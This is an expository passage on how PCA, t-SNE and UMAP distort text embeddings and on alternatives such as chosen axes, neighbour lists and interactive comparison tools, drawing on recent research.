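In the example of the dog and the man, PCA and t-SNE both hid the gaps that keep BERTScore at 0.90. That example used six invented, highly symmetric vectors, so it proves little about real embeddings. But theorems from 2025 show that t-SNE loses certain information about distances on every dataset, and that for most patterns of neighbours no flat plot can show every neighbour correctly. A reader who sees only the plot cannot detect these errors, and the usual measures of plot quality detect only some of them.

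### Adding a constant to every squared distance

t-SNE gives each point *j* a share of point *i*'s neighbourhood, which depends on the squared distance between them and on the width σᵢ of the bell curve around *i*. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, examined what happens if the same constant *C* is added to all the squared distances. The new share is

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}=p_{j|i}$$

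The factor containing *C* appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. With the old widths, the shares and the perplexity are unchanged, so the program keeps those widths. The rest of the calculation uses only the shares. Any layout that t-SNE could produce for the first dataset is therefore also possible for the second.

Three points on a line, P at 0, Q at 1 and R at 3, show how much this can hide:

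| Pair | Distance | Squared distance | Squared distance plus 100 | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 1 | 101 | 10.05 |
| Q and R | 2 | 4 | 104 | 10.20 |
| P and R | 3 | 9 | 109 | 10.44 |

If 2σ² is 8 for the curve around P, Q's share is 0.73 and R's is 0.27, both before and after the change. The shares stay the same even though R was three times as far from P as Q was, and is now only 4 per cent further away.

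We can construct data with the new distances by giving each point its own extra coordinate, which is √50 for that point and 0 for the others. Any two points then differ in two of the extra coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 to their squared distance. Random noise in a long vector has nearly the same effect, because the noise in one point is almost at a right angle to the noise in any other. It can therefore be an advantage that t-SNE ignores the constant. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimensions increased, but the t-SNE plot stayed much the same.

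Adding the same constant to every squared distance changes a text metric's score. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so adding 0.4 to every squared distance lowers every cosine by 0.20. BERTScore depends on how high the cosines are, so in the example with the dog it would fall from 0.90 to 0.70. The t-SNE plot would not change at any perplexity, because it depends on how much the cosines differ from each other.

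UMAP has a similar property. It subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour from that point's other distances, so a constant added to all the plain distances cancels. With cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), lowering every cosine by 0.20 therefore leaves UMAP's link weights unchanged.

### Exaggerated clusters

The constant matters most for clusters, which are what people usually look for in these plots. Bergam and colleagues measured them with the silhouette score. If *a* is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster, and *b* its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster, the point's score is

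$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A dataset's score is the average over all its points. It is close to 1 for tight clusters that lie far apart and close to 0 if the clusters barely differ from their surroundings.

Suppose points in the same cluster are all 1 apart and points in different clusters are all 3 apart. The silhouette score is about 0.67. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances from 1 to 10.05 and from 3 to 10.44. The score drops to 0.04, but the t-SNE layouts stay the same. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction, however small, there is another dataset with the same t-SNE layouts but only that fraction of the silhouette score. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data that scores almost 0.

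They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers each. The two t-SNE plots were almost indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor were far weaker. UMAP plots of the two datasets also looked alike, apart from the positions of the clusters. Reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE, as many analysts do, stops the constant from cancelling exactly, but in a test on 1,000 artificial points, data with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots.

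The impostor's clusters are weak but real, because every cell still has its neighbours in the same order. This theorem therefore shows that t-SNE can exaggerate clusters. Another result from Bergam and colleagues comes closer to showing that it can draw them from almost nothing. Every layout that t-SNE can produce is also a possible layout for some dataset in which all the points are nearly the same distance apart. They demonstrated this with 200 points whose squared distances differed by about 1 per cent at most. Tiny changes to those distances produced completely different plots. Many datasets with long vectors have nearly equal distances, so this could plausibly happen with real data.

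### Added points and outliers

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, drawn from two groups that t-SNE separated clearly, and added one point at the average position of all the others. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but remained visible in the PCA plot. The same thing happened to t-SNE with 1,000 and with 5,000 points.

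The reason is that the average of many points in a high-dimensional space is closer to each of them than the points are to one another. If the 400 points were all 1 apart, the added point, as their average, would be about 0.71 from each. At a perplexity of 30, each point would then give the added point about 55 per cent of its neighbour weight and divide the rest among the 399 others. Each point's slight preference for its own group would influence the layout much less.

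A test on text gave a similar result. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. They added 220 points, each a blend of a cluster centre and ten random articles, and the silhouette score of the articles on the t-SNE plot fell by about half. They chose these points to disrupt the plot, so the test shows that a plot of text embeddings can be distorted this way, but not how often that happens.

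Points far from the rest cause the opposite problem, because t-SNE draws them in. When Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 distant points to the same articles, the topic clusters looked no worse. They measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty strip between it and the other points by the largest distance among those others (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). With many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 in any t-SNE layout, however large it is in the data. In practice it was seldom above 0.2.

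The limit follows from the way t-SNE assigns probabilities. For each point, however remote, it divides a total probability of 1 among the other points. It then averages the two probabilities for each pair and divides by the number of points *n*, which leaves an outlier with a total of at least 1/(2*n*). On the page, the outlier's total would shrink towards zero as it moved away from the other points. If it were placed very far away, its total would be too low, and the springs would pull it back.

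In a set of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other records, whereas t-SNE mixed them in. t-SNE could do the same with a mistranslated word. The word would have a low cosine with its best match in the reference, which lowers BERTScore's precision, but t-SNE would still have to place it near other points. UMAP also suppresses outliers and tends to put them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE leaves them at the edge.

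### How many dimensions do neighbours need?

A different method might avoid the faults of t-SNE. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked what any method could achieve if it only had to keep neighbours close and everything else further away. They describe the data as a graph, in which a link joins each pair of neighbours. A plot preserves the graph if there is some cutoff distance *r* such that

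$$\text{linked points are less than } r \text{ apart, and unlinked points at least } \alpha r \text{ apart}$$

With α = 1, a reader could recover all the links by joining every pair of points closer than *r*. A smaller α allows some unlinked points to lie closer together than some linked ones.

Even a small graph can be impossible to draw accurately on a page. Suppose a plot must place neighbours within a distance *r* of each other and all other pairs farther apart. If a word with many senses has six neighbours, and no two of the six are neighbours of each other, then all six must lie within *r* of the word but more than *r* from one another. Seen from the word, any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart. Only five such angles fit into a full turn, so the plot will show at least one relationship wrongly.

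Snoeck and colleagues prove that most graphs are this awkward. If *n* is at least 82, all but a tiny fraction of the possible graphs on *n* points, at most 2 to the power −*n*/5, need a dimension of at least

$$\frac{\ln n-2\ln 2}{2\ln(8/\alpha)}$$

This holds for any kind of space, including curved spaces and others with unusual distances. The paper has a much stronger result for ordinary (Euclidean) space with α = 1, where almost all graphs need at least *n*/15 − 1/4 dimensions.

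| Points | Minimum dimension, any space | Minimum dimension, ordinary space |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 667 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.99 | 66,667 |

The middle column uses the doubling dimension, the smallest *d* for which 2*ᵈ* balls of half the radius can cover any ball. A flat page has a doubling dimension of 3, because covering a disc takes more than four half-size discs but no more than eight, so the general bound excludes a flat page only above about 1.05 million points. The bound in the right-hand column excludes it from 34 points onwards, but only if the plot must separate neighbours from non-neighbours with a clean cutoff. If some overlap is acceptable (α below 1), the number of dimensions needed in ordinary space grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

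Neither column describes typical text embeddings. "Most graphs" means most of all possible graphs, and a typical one links about half of all pairs of points. With 1,000 tokens, each would have about 500 neighbours, whereas UMAP uses 15 by default. For graphs where every point has the same small number of neighbours, the dimension needed in ordinary space again grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Snoeck and colleagues also give a lower bound for such graphs, but with 16 neighbours per point it rules out a flat plot only above roughly 20 million points. The links in their typical graphs are also random. In text embeddings, words that share a neighbour are often neighbours themselves, which makes the graph easier to draw.

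They also studied random graphs with built-in clusters and found that clear clusters generally don't solve the problem. The requirement stops growing with the number of points only if every pair within a cluster is linked and the plot may use a lenient cutoff. For word data, the theorems therefore show only that no projection is guaranteed to keep all neighbours for every input, so an analyst has to check how many it kept for the texts in question.

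### The case for t-SNE and UMAP

Bergam and colleagues credit several earlier papers, including one that Sanjeev Arora, Wei Hu and Pravesh Kothari published in 2018, with proving that t-SNE shows well-separated clusters in the data as separate groups in the plot. This is consistent with the later theorems, because a reader has to infer the data's structure from the plot, and that inference fails. The proofs also do not cover all clustered data. In 2021, Zhirong Yang and colleagues found real datasets whose clusters t-SNE did not show, and these data did not meet the proofs' conditions for separation.

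Biologists have had a similar argument about plots of single cells, where each point is a cell and the long vector records the activity of its genes. In 2023, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* that t-SNE and UMAP distort these data so badly that researchers should not use them for exploration. They fitted cells into the outline of an elephant and argued that the usual plots were no less arbitrary. Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak replied in 2024 with *The Art of Seeing the Elephant in the Room*. They accepted that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but objected that Chari and Pachter had used unsuitable measures of quality. They found that t-SNE and UMAP did much better than the elephant on measures of how well a plot keeps neighbours and known cell types together.

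Both sides accept that flat plots distort distances, and they disagree more about what the plots are for than about the plots themselves. A biologist who wants to see which cells belong together can accept the distortion. It is a problem for anyone using a plot to explain BERTScore or MoverScore, because these scores are calculated from the cosines or distances themselves.

### Trustworthiness, continuity and stress

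Programs can compare a plot with the original vectors and report how well they agree. Trustworthiness looks for false neighbours, points that are close on the plot but not in the data. For *n* points and a neighbourhood of *k*, it is

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in U_i}(r_{ij}-k)$$

Here *Uᵢ* contains the points that are among the *k* nearest to *i* on the plot but not in the data, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of *j* in the data, with 1 for the nearest point. A false neighbour that ranks 500th in the data adds a larger penalty than one that ranks 12th. Continuity uses the same formula with plot and data exchanged, so it penalises true neighbours that the plot has moved away.

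Trustworthiness scores are easy to misread because points placed on the page at random score about 0.5, not 0, when *k* is small compared with *n*. The average rank of a plotted neighbour in that case is about *n*/2.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, report trustworthiness for three projections of the same vectors. They gave the language model Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums to solve, each with three long numbers, and recorded the 2,560 numbers in its final layer as it wrote one digit of the answer. The scores below use *k* = 50. The last column shows the average number of places by which a plotted neighbour falls outside the true 50, counting correct neighbours as 0. It is derived from the formula, assuming that all 10,000 sums were included.

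| Projection | Trustworthiness | Average error in rank |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.863 | 1,357 |
| t-SNE | 0.991 | 92 |
| UMAP | 0.995 | 47 |

PCA did far worse, and its first two directions accounted for only 18 per cent of the variance. Its plot showed a group for each digit but not the finer strands within the groups, which correspond to the amount carried from the column to the right. t-SNE and UMAP both showed the strands. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the pattern is real than Wen and colleagues take it to be, because both methods work from near neighbours and can exaggerate patterns. Wen and colleagues also measured cosine distances in the original 2,560 dimensions and found the same ordering along the strands, which is more convincing because it involves no projection.

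Near-perfect trustworthiness does not rule out exaggerated clusters, because the formula uses only ranks. Adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the order of the distances unchanged. A dataset and its impostor therefore have the same neighbours with the same ranks. If their plots are also the same, the clusters with a silhouette of 0.67 and those with 0.04 would receive the same trustworthiness and continuity at every *k*. The rank correlation of distances, which Susam and colleagues used to compare projections, would also be the same.

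Stress uses the distances themselves, so it can detect the difference. A plot that puts P, Q and R at 0, 1 and 3 has the maximum trustworthiness of 1 for *k* = 1, for both the original points and the altered ones. Its stress is 0 for the original points but 0.13 of the total squared distance for the altered ones, even after enlarging the plot to fit them as well as possible.

In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) consider the usual measures helpful for comparing plots but hardly useful for judging a single one. One of their objections is that few readers would know what to make of a stress of 0.13. Trustworthiness also depends on *k*, and there is no agreement on whether *k* should match the perplexity or UMAP's number of neighbours.

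They propose two measures to help explain why a plot doesn't show the clusters someone expects. Both are calculated from the network of neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds before drawing anything. Precision is the proportion of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label, and recall is based on how many of those points it is linked to. For the six tokens, with the words as labels and a perplexity of 3, precision is 0.67 and recall is 1. Low values mean that the problem is in the data or the settings, since a layout can't show groups that the network lacks. If the values are high and the clusters are still missing, the problem is in the layout. These measures don't detect exaggeration either, because adding a constant doesn't change the network in t-SNE.

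### Neighbours lost in text embeddings

An analyst can also count how many of a text's nearest neighbours remain neighbours after a projection. Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) did this for word and sentence embeddings in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*. They found each item's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, shortened the vectors with PCA, and counted how many of the ten were still among the nearest ten. The word vectors started with 200 numbers each and came from CBOW and skip-gram, the two training methods of word2vec, and from random indexing, another way to make static word vectors. The sentence vectors came from MiniLM, a small encoder that produces 384 numbers per sentence.

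| Embeddings | About a third to a half of the numbers kept | 32 numbers kept |
|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 62% | 26% |
| Skip-gram | 59% | 28% |
| Random indexing | 82% | 48% |
| MiniLM | 63% | 38% |

The study stops at 32 dimensions, and a plot has 2. Since the share of neighbours kept fell with every further cut, a PCA plot of the same embeddings would probably keep far fewer. Analysts are advised to shorten long vectors to about 50 numbers before running t-SNE, but at that length CBOW had already lost 62 per cent of its neighbours. A trustworthiness score calculated against the shortened vectors will not include this loss.

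Items vary widely around these averages, so a low average loss does not guarantee that a particular word is in the right place. For the static embeddings, the standard deviation at 32 numbers was about 0.2, or two neighbours out of ten. Loganathan and colleagues found two properties of the full vectors that helped predict which items are distorted most, for all the embeddings they tested. One is the share of an item's squared length, after centring, that lies in the directions PCA keeps. The other is how clearly the item's ten nearest neighbours stand out from the next twenty. An analyst could therefore calculate how much of each word's vector the plot of a translation leaves out, and treat the positions of the worst affected words with caution.

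### Repeated runs

t-SNE and UMAP can produce a different layout each time they run, so it seems sensible to run them repeatedly and trust whatever stays the same. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, tried this with UMAP at its default settings on 31 datasets. They made 1,000 plots of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, and 100 or 10 plots of the larger ones. To compare two plots, they first aligned them as closely as possible, so that a mere rotation did not count as a difference, and then measured how far apart the matching points still were.

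The amount of variation differed greatly between datasets. On one made of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run, even with the same settings. Plots of random points drawn from a three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters, hardly varied. But they consistently showed meaningless patches of higher and lower density, because UMAP fitted the accidental gaps in the sample the same way each time.

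Repeating the runs therefore reveals instability, but not errors that every run shares, such as exaggeration. An impostor dataset could pass a test of 1,000 runs as easily as the original, because t-SNE works from the same neighbour probabilities each time.

Nylund and colleagues suggest altering the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points, and then plotting each point's median position. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced the false patches in the random cloud without much effect on the average quality scores. More noise made the plots worse at preserving near neighbours, though often better at showing the overall arrangement. They also designed ways to display the variation, such as an ellipse around each point that covers most of its positions across the runs. This would show a reader that the position of "dog" is uncertain. Nylund and colleagues have not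 yet tested whether readers draw better conclusions from such displays.

### How analysts read the plots

The most detailed evidence on what people do with projections comes from published research. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cited the original publications on dimensionality reduction methods. They then read 71 papers closely (20 each from biology and chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics) and noted what each paper's authors had inferred from the plot.

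| What the authors interpreted | Papers out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Several clusters and how they compare | 46 |
| Regions, axes or directions of the whole plot | 34 |
| The relation to another variable, often shown by colour | 29 |
| A single cluster | 23 |
| A single point | 9 |
| Several individual points | 8 |
| Outliers | 5 |

Comparing clusters is the most common way to read a flat plot and one of the riskiest. Cashman and colleagues found authors who interpreted the distance between two clusters on plots that do not preserve such distances. Others labelled the axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2" or added grid lines, as if the directions had a meaning, and one paper used the four quadrants of a plot to define four clusters. Some ran statistical tests on the projected points, although the projection had already altered the data. Most papers did not report settings such as the perplexity, so a reader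 cannot tell whether the authors tried several and kept the most flattering plot. Cashman and colleagues call misinterpretation common, but they give examples of these errors, not counts.

They also criticise the widespread use of PCA to find clusters, because points that form a cluster on a PCA plot may not form one in the original data. Using t-SNE instead also carries a risk, since the results of Bergam and colleagues suggest that it may make weak groups look strong. Cashman and colleagues recognise that scientists have a reason to prefer PCA, which allows some conclusions about distances and directions.

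Many authors used the plot as an informal test of whether groups can be separated. In one study, researchers measured honey with an electronic tongue, a set of sensors for liquids, to see whether the readings could identify the flower the honey came from. They took the visible separation of the groups on a PCA plot as confirmation. Cashman and colleagues recommend training a classifier on the full measurements instead, because a projection discards some of the information that might separate the groups.

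Misreading a plot can have consequences outside research. Nylund and colleagues describe a UMAP plot published by a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The points were coloured by participants' self-reported race and appeared to form clearly separate clusters. Critics objected that the figure falsely implied that race is biologically determined. Nylund and colleagues attribute the sharp clusters to UMAP and point out that the figure did not show how uncertain the positions were.

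Hyeon Jeon, who also worked on the review of four fields, investigated the causes of such errors with other colleagues in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025). Their main explanation, based on a review of papers and interviews with users and specialists, is that many users don't know enough about how the methods work. They also found that earlier attempts to correct this hadn't worked. One remedy they discuss is to let software choose the projection. That might prevent some unsuitable choices, but the user would still have to interpret the result.

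Experiments with human readers have mostly tested which projection suits which task. Cashman and colleagues cite a study by Jiazhi Xia and others, which found that t-SNE and UMAP were the best methods for identifying clusters and that PCA was unsuitable. The study covered four tasks: finding clusters, deciding which cluster a point belongs to, comparing how dense clusters are, and finding the cluster closest to a given one. None of these tests whether readers can judge the distance between two individual tokens, which they would need to do to explain a BERTScore from a plot.

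## What can be seen by choosing the axes or listing neighbours?

A display can avoid the distortions of PCA, t-SNE and UMAP by showing less. It can place words along one direction the analyst chooses, or show only how far other words are from one particular word. The positions are calculated exactly from the original vectors, but the display leaves out anything the analyst did not ask about.

### An axis between two words

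Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the embeddings of job titles carry an association with gender. Subtracting the vector of "she" from the vector of "he" gives a direction that can serve as an axis. With **h** and **s** for these two vectors, the position of a word **w** is

$$\text{position}(\mathbf{w})=\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{s})}{\|\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{s}\|}$$

If all the vectors have length 1, the top line is simply the word's cosine with "he" minus its cosine with "she".

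Take "he" as (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "she" as (0, 0.8, 0.6). The difference is (0.8, −0.8, 0), which has a length of 1.13. Five more invented vectors of length 1 then have these positions:

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "captain" | (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| "teacher" | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| "nurse" | (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | 0.67 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
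| "skirt" | (1/3, 2/3, −2/3) | −0.13 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| "granite" | (0, 0, −1) | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |

"Captain" falls on the "he" side and "nurse" on the "she" side. "Skirt" and "nurse" land on the same spot because the axis ignores the third number, although the cosine between them is only 0.11. "Teacher" is at zero because it is equally close to both pronouns, while "granite" is at zero because it is far from both. Someone who saw only the axis could not tell these two cases apart.

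The tool *Parallax* (Molino, Wang and Zhang, 2019) avoids this last confusion by giving each side its own axis. The user writes a formula for each axis, and the program plots every word at its cosine similarity with the two resulting vectors. The paper's formulas for gender are the average of "he" and "him" and the average of "she" and "her". On a plot with "he" and "she" as the two axes, "teacher" would be at (0.73, 0.73) and "granite" at (−0.60, −0.60).

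Molino and colleagues tried this on GloVe embeddings, a static type similar to word2vec, with 50 numbers per word. In vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text, "nurse", "dancer" and "maid" were the professions closest to the female axis, and "boss", "captain" and "commander" were closer to the male one. They then added vectors trained on 2 billion tweets and drew a line from each word's position in the first set to its position in the second. "Chef" and "doctor" were closer to the male axis on Twitter than in Wikipedia, while "dancer" and "secretary" were more balanced. The two sets can be compared this way because "he" and "she" exist in both, whereas two PCA plots can't because each has its own axes. Molino and colleagues add that a statistical test would be needed to establish that such shifts are significant.

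### Separating the senses of a word

A static embedding gives "suit" a single vector that mixes clothing with law. Parallax can remove part of such a mixture with an operation that Dominic Widdows proposed in 2003:

$$\text{nqnot}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\mathbf{a}-\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{b}\|^2}\,\mathbf{b}$$

The operation subtracts the part of **a** that points along **b**, so the result is at a right angle to **b**. If "suit" were (3, 4) and "lawsuit" were (5, 0), the operation would subtract (3, 0) from "suit" and leave (0, 4).

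Molino and colleagues plotted the 20,000 most frequent words on two axes, "suit" without "lawsuit" and "suit" without "dress". The words closest to the first axis were about clothes, and those closest to the second were about law. They separated the technology and food senses of "apple" in the same way.

Molino and colleagues also compared two words with similar vectors, "google" and "microsoft". A t-SNE plot showed little except that the related words were near each other. When the two names were used as axes, "twitter" and "youtube" were closer to "google", and "xbox" and "antitrust" were closer to "microsoft". Some of this contrast comes from how the words were selected. They wanted the most polarised words, so they dropped any word whose cosine with the sum of the two names was 0.75 or more, which removed the words that the two companies have most in common.

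Twelve data scientists and machine-learning researchers tested the method against t-SNE. For pairs such as "nerd" and "geek", they listed five words related to both or closer to one of them, and Molino and colleagues compared the answers with a list from two linguistics experts. In half of the questions, random numbers replaced the words on the plot. The participants were more accurate with chosen axes, even when the t-SNE plot showed words and the plot with chosen axes showed only numbers. Nine of the twelve preferred the chosen axes. But the chosen axes were always the words in the question, so the study shows that they help people who already know what to ask. It did not test whether participants would have picked the right axes themselves.

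### Analogies

The best-known finding about directions in word embeddings is that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". If the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", the lines joining each pair should be parallel. Researchers usually illustrate this with a PCA plot of selected pairs.

Liu, Bremer and colleagues found in *Visual Exploration of Semantic Relationships in Neural Word Embeddings* that such plots can hide a direction that word pairs share, or exaggerate one. PCA takes no account of which words form pairs. When they plotted singular nouns with their plurals, PCA separated animals from fruits and did not bring out the step from singular to plural. For countries and nationalities, the lines looked parallel on the PCA plot, but in the original 300 dimensions most of the directions had a cosine distance of 0.3 to 0.5 from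 each other, which means angles of about 45 to 60 degrees. This surprised one of the language researchers who worked with the team, because this group had some of the most parallel-looking lines.

Instead of PCA, Liu and colleagues train a linear classifier, a support vector machine, to find the flat boundary that best separates two kinds of word, such as singular and plural. The horizontal axis runs at a right angle to this boundary. They offer two options for the vertical axis. One makes the line between the words of each pair as level as possible while preserving distances among words of the same kind. The other applies PCA to the words of one kind only. For the nouns, this produced neat groups of fruits and animals, with roughly parallel lines between the paired words.

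An axis fitted like this can show a pattern in almost any data. A typical plot has about 60 words with 300 numbers each, and in 300 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any division of 60 points into two groups. Liu and colleagues therefore run the same procedure on many sets of random word pairs, record how far from parallel the lines are, and show in the tool how the real pairs compare. Singular and plural nouns did far better than random pairs, and countries with their capitals did better than adjectives with their opposites. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are an easy standard to beat, but they found several analogy plots that did not beat it.

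They also list the words at both ends of the axis, taken from the 10,000 most frequent words. For the male–female direction, these included names and stereotypical jobs. The list is a stronger test than the plot because most of its words were not used to fit the axis. Lists for an axis from "-ing" to "-ed" verb forms also showed that word2vec put the right kinds of word at the ends, while GloVe made several mistakes.

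### Leaving out the input words

Analogy tests usually exclude the three input words from the possible answers, which makes a difference to the example of the king. Assume that the four vectors have length 1 and these cosines:

- "king" and "queen" 0.75, "man" and "woman" 0.80
- "king" and "man" 0.50, "queen" and "woman" 0.50
- "king" and "woman" 0.40, "queen" and "man" 0.40

The dot product of "king" − "man" + "woman" with "king" is 1 − 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90. With "queen" it is 0.75 − 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.85. The nearest word is "king", because "man" and "woman" have similar vectors and swapping one for the other changes the result only slightly. "Queen" is the nearest once "king" is excluded. But "queen" is also the nearest neighbour of "king" itself, so looking up that neighbour would give the same answer without the arithmetic. A correct answer is good evidence of a gender direction only if the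 starting word's nearest neighbour would have been wrong.

Real embeddings show the same effect, though not for every analogy. Molino and colleagues plotted "king" − "man" against "woman", and the words furthest along both axes were "king" and "queen". When they plotted "italy" − "france" against "paris", "rome" was furthest without excluding any words. In 2016, Tal Linzen had already criticised the use of analogies to grade embeddings. Liu and colleagues add that a single accuracy figure hides how much the standard test's 14 groups of analogies differ.

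### Lists and rows of neighbours

The simplest display is a list of the words nearest to a given word. In *Interactive Analysis of Word Vector Embeddings*, Heimerl and Gleicher (2018) reviewed 111 papers and identified seven tasks that people perform with word embeddings. They considered existing plots unsuitable for most of these tasks and designed three displays of their own.

| Task | What the analyst calculates | Display |
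|---|---|---|
| Rank pairs of words by similarity | cosine | similarity row |
| View a word's neighbours | cosine | similarity row |
| Pick a synonym from a list | cosine | similarity row |
| Compare concepts, each an average of several words | average, then cosine | similarity row |
| Complete an analogy | difference between vectors, then cosine | similarity row |
| Arrange words between two opposites, such as "happy" and "sad" | position on an axis | plot with chosen axes |
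| Predict which words occur together | estimated frequency of occurring together | coloured table |

A similarity row puts the chosen word at one end of a line and its nearest neighbours along it at their true distances from that word. The row for "elephant" contains ten words, among them "tiger", "monkey" and the plural "elephants". A note shows how large the neighbourhood is compared with those of other words, because an isolated word's nearest neighbours may have little to do with it. The row does not show how far the neighbours are from one another. Heimerl and Gleicher tried adding this information with PCA, multidimensional scaling and t-SNE on small sets of words, but couldn't tell how much of the resulting pattern was noise.

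This display suits BERTScore better than a flat plot does. A row for one reference token, with the candidate's tokens along it, would show the exact cosines from which BERTScore takes the maximum.

Stacked rows allow comparisons, and one comparison shows that two word pairs that could each define a gender direction can lead to different neighbours. Heimerl and Gleicher tried to turn "aunt" into "uncle" in two ways, by adding "man" − "woman" and by adding "brother" − "sister". Both results had "uncle" as their nearest neighbour. The other neighbours of the "brother" version were mostly male relatives, as they are for "uncle" itself, while those of the "man" version included general words such as "boy" and female relatives, even "aunt".

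The coloured table helps to explain why words are neighbours. Each row is a word the user has picked. The columns are the words whose estimated frequency near the picked words varies most from one picked word to another. In the table, words for male relatives were associated with titles such as "king" and "duke". Heimerl and Gleicher suspect that this comes from Wikipedia's accounts of royal successions. If so, part of the apparent meaning of "uncle" is a peculiarity of the training text.

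### Interactive tools

Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022), in *Emblaze*, interviewed nine people who work with embeddings in fields from language to biology. All had used t-SNE, UMAP or similar methods, but several distrusted the clusters, and one said t-SNE was useful mainly when the model had already learned what was wanted. For some, nearest neighbours were the most important tool. Others found neighbour lists too slow for large datasets, because someone has to decide which words to look up.

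Interactive tools combine a plot, which helps the user find a word, with a list of the word's true neighbours. Google's Embedding Projector is an early example. Clicking on a point lists its nearest neighbours with their distances and highlights them on the plot (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016, *Embedding Projector*). If the highlighted points are scattered, the projection has separated points that are close together in the embedding. The tool can also draw an axis between the centres of two groups of points that the user finds by text search. In a set of short email replies, this revealed a regular relationship between phrases ending in a full stop and phrases ending in an exclamation mark.

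embComp compares two embeddings of the same items. Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues (2019), in *embComp*, count how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both, and how far down the list the others have moved. One of the two embeddings can itself be a flat plot. When they compared a t-SNE plot of documents with the original vectors, they picked out 28 documents that had kept only 7 of their 50 nearest neighbours. Many of these lay close to clusters made up mostly of documents that had not been their neighbours. A trustworthiness score for the whole plot would not have identified them.

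Heimerl and colleagues also used embComp to study changes in English by comparing an embedding from more than 50,000 books printed between 1475 and 1700 with one from Wikipedia. "Cup" had moved from drinking vessels to trophies, and "crisis" from illness to finance and conflict. The neighbours of "parent" had changed from "child" and "mother" to "subsidiary" and "acquisition", but the researchers attributed this more to Wikipedia's many articles on companies than to a change in the language. The tool handles only two embeddings at a time. It also takes some learning, and the researchers operated it themselves in the sessions with language experts.

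Emblaze can compare more than two plots. It moves the points from one plot to the next and draws a trail behind each point, which is thicker if more of the point's original neighbours have changed. In one trial, a researcher made five UMAP plots of 1,500 mammogram patches. A patch labelled as a lesion lay among the normal tissue in four of them, and the researcher concluded that the label was probably wrong. UMAP can repeat an error from run to run, so a doctor would still have to confirm the label. Another user compared BERT before and after extra training on a network of facts. Phrases such as "blue umbrella" were among the neighbours of colour words before this training but not after. The same comparison would show how training on human ratings changes the embeddings in COMET.

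All these examples give each item one vector per model, whereas LayerFlow follows each occurrence of a word through the layers of BERT. Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), in *LayerFlow*, place the plots of successive layers side by side and connect each occurrence to itself in the next layer. Several warnings about distortion can appear on top:

- outlines of the clusters found in the original vectors
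- lines from each point to its true nearest neighbours
- a colour for how well the plot preserves each point's neighbourhood
- a table of the original distances

A computational linguist used the tool to study words with several meanings. For "cell", PCA separated mobile phones from the other senses and, in some layers, biological cells from prison cells. For "post", UMAP drew distinct clusters in the early layers. But the table of distances showed that nearly all the occurrences there were very similar, and the lines ran from one cluster to another. A static plot of those layers would have suggested that BERT had already separated the meanings.

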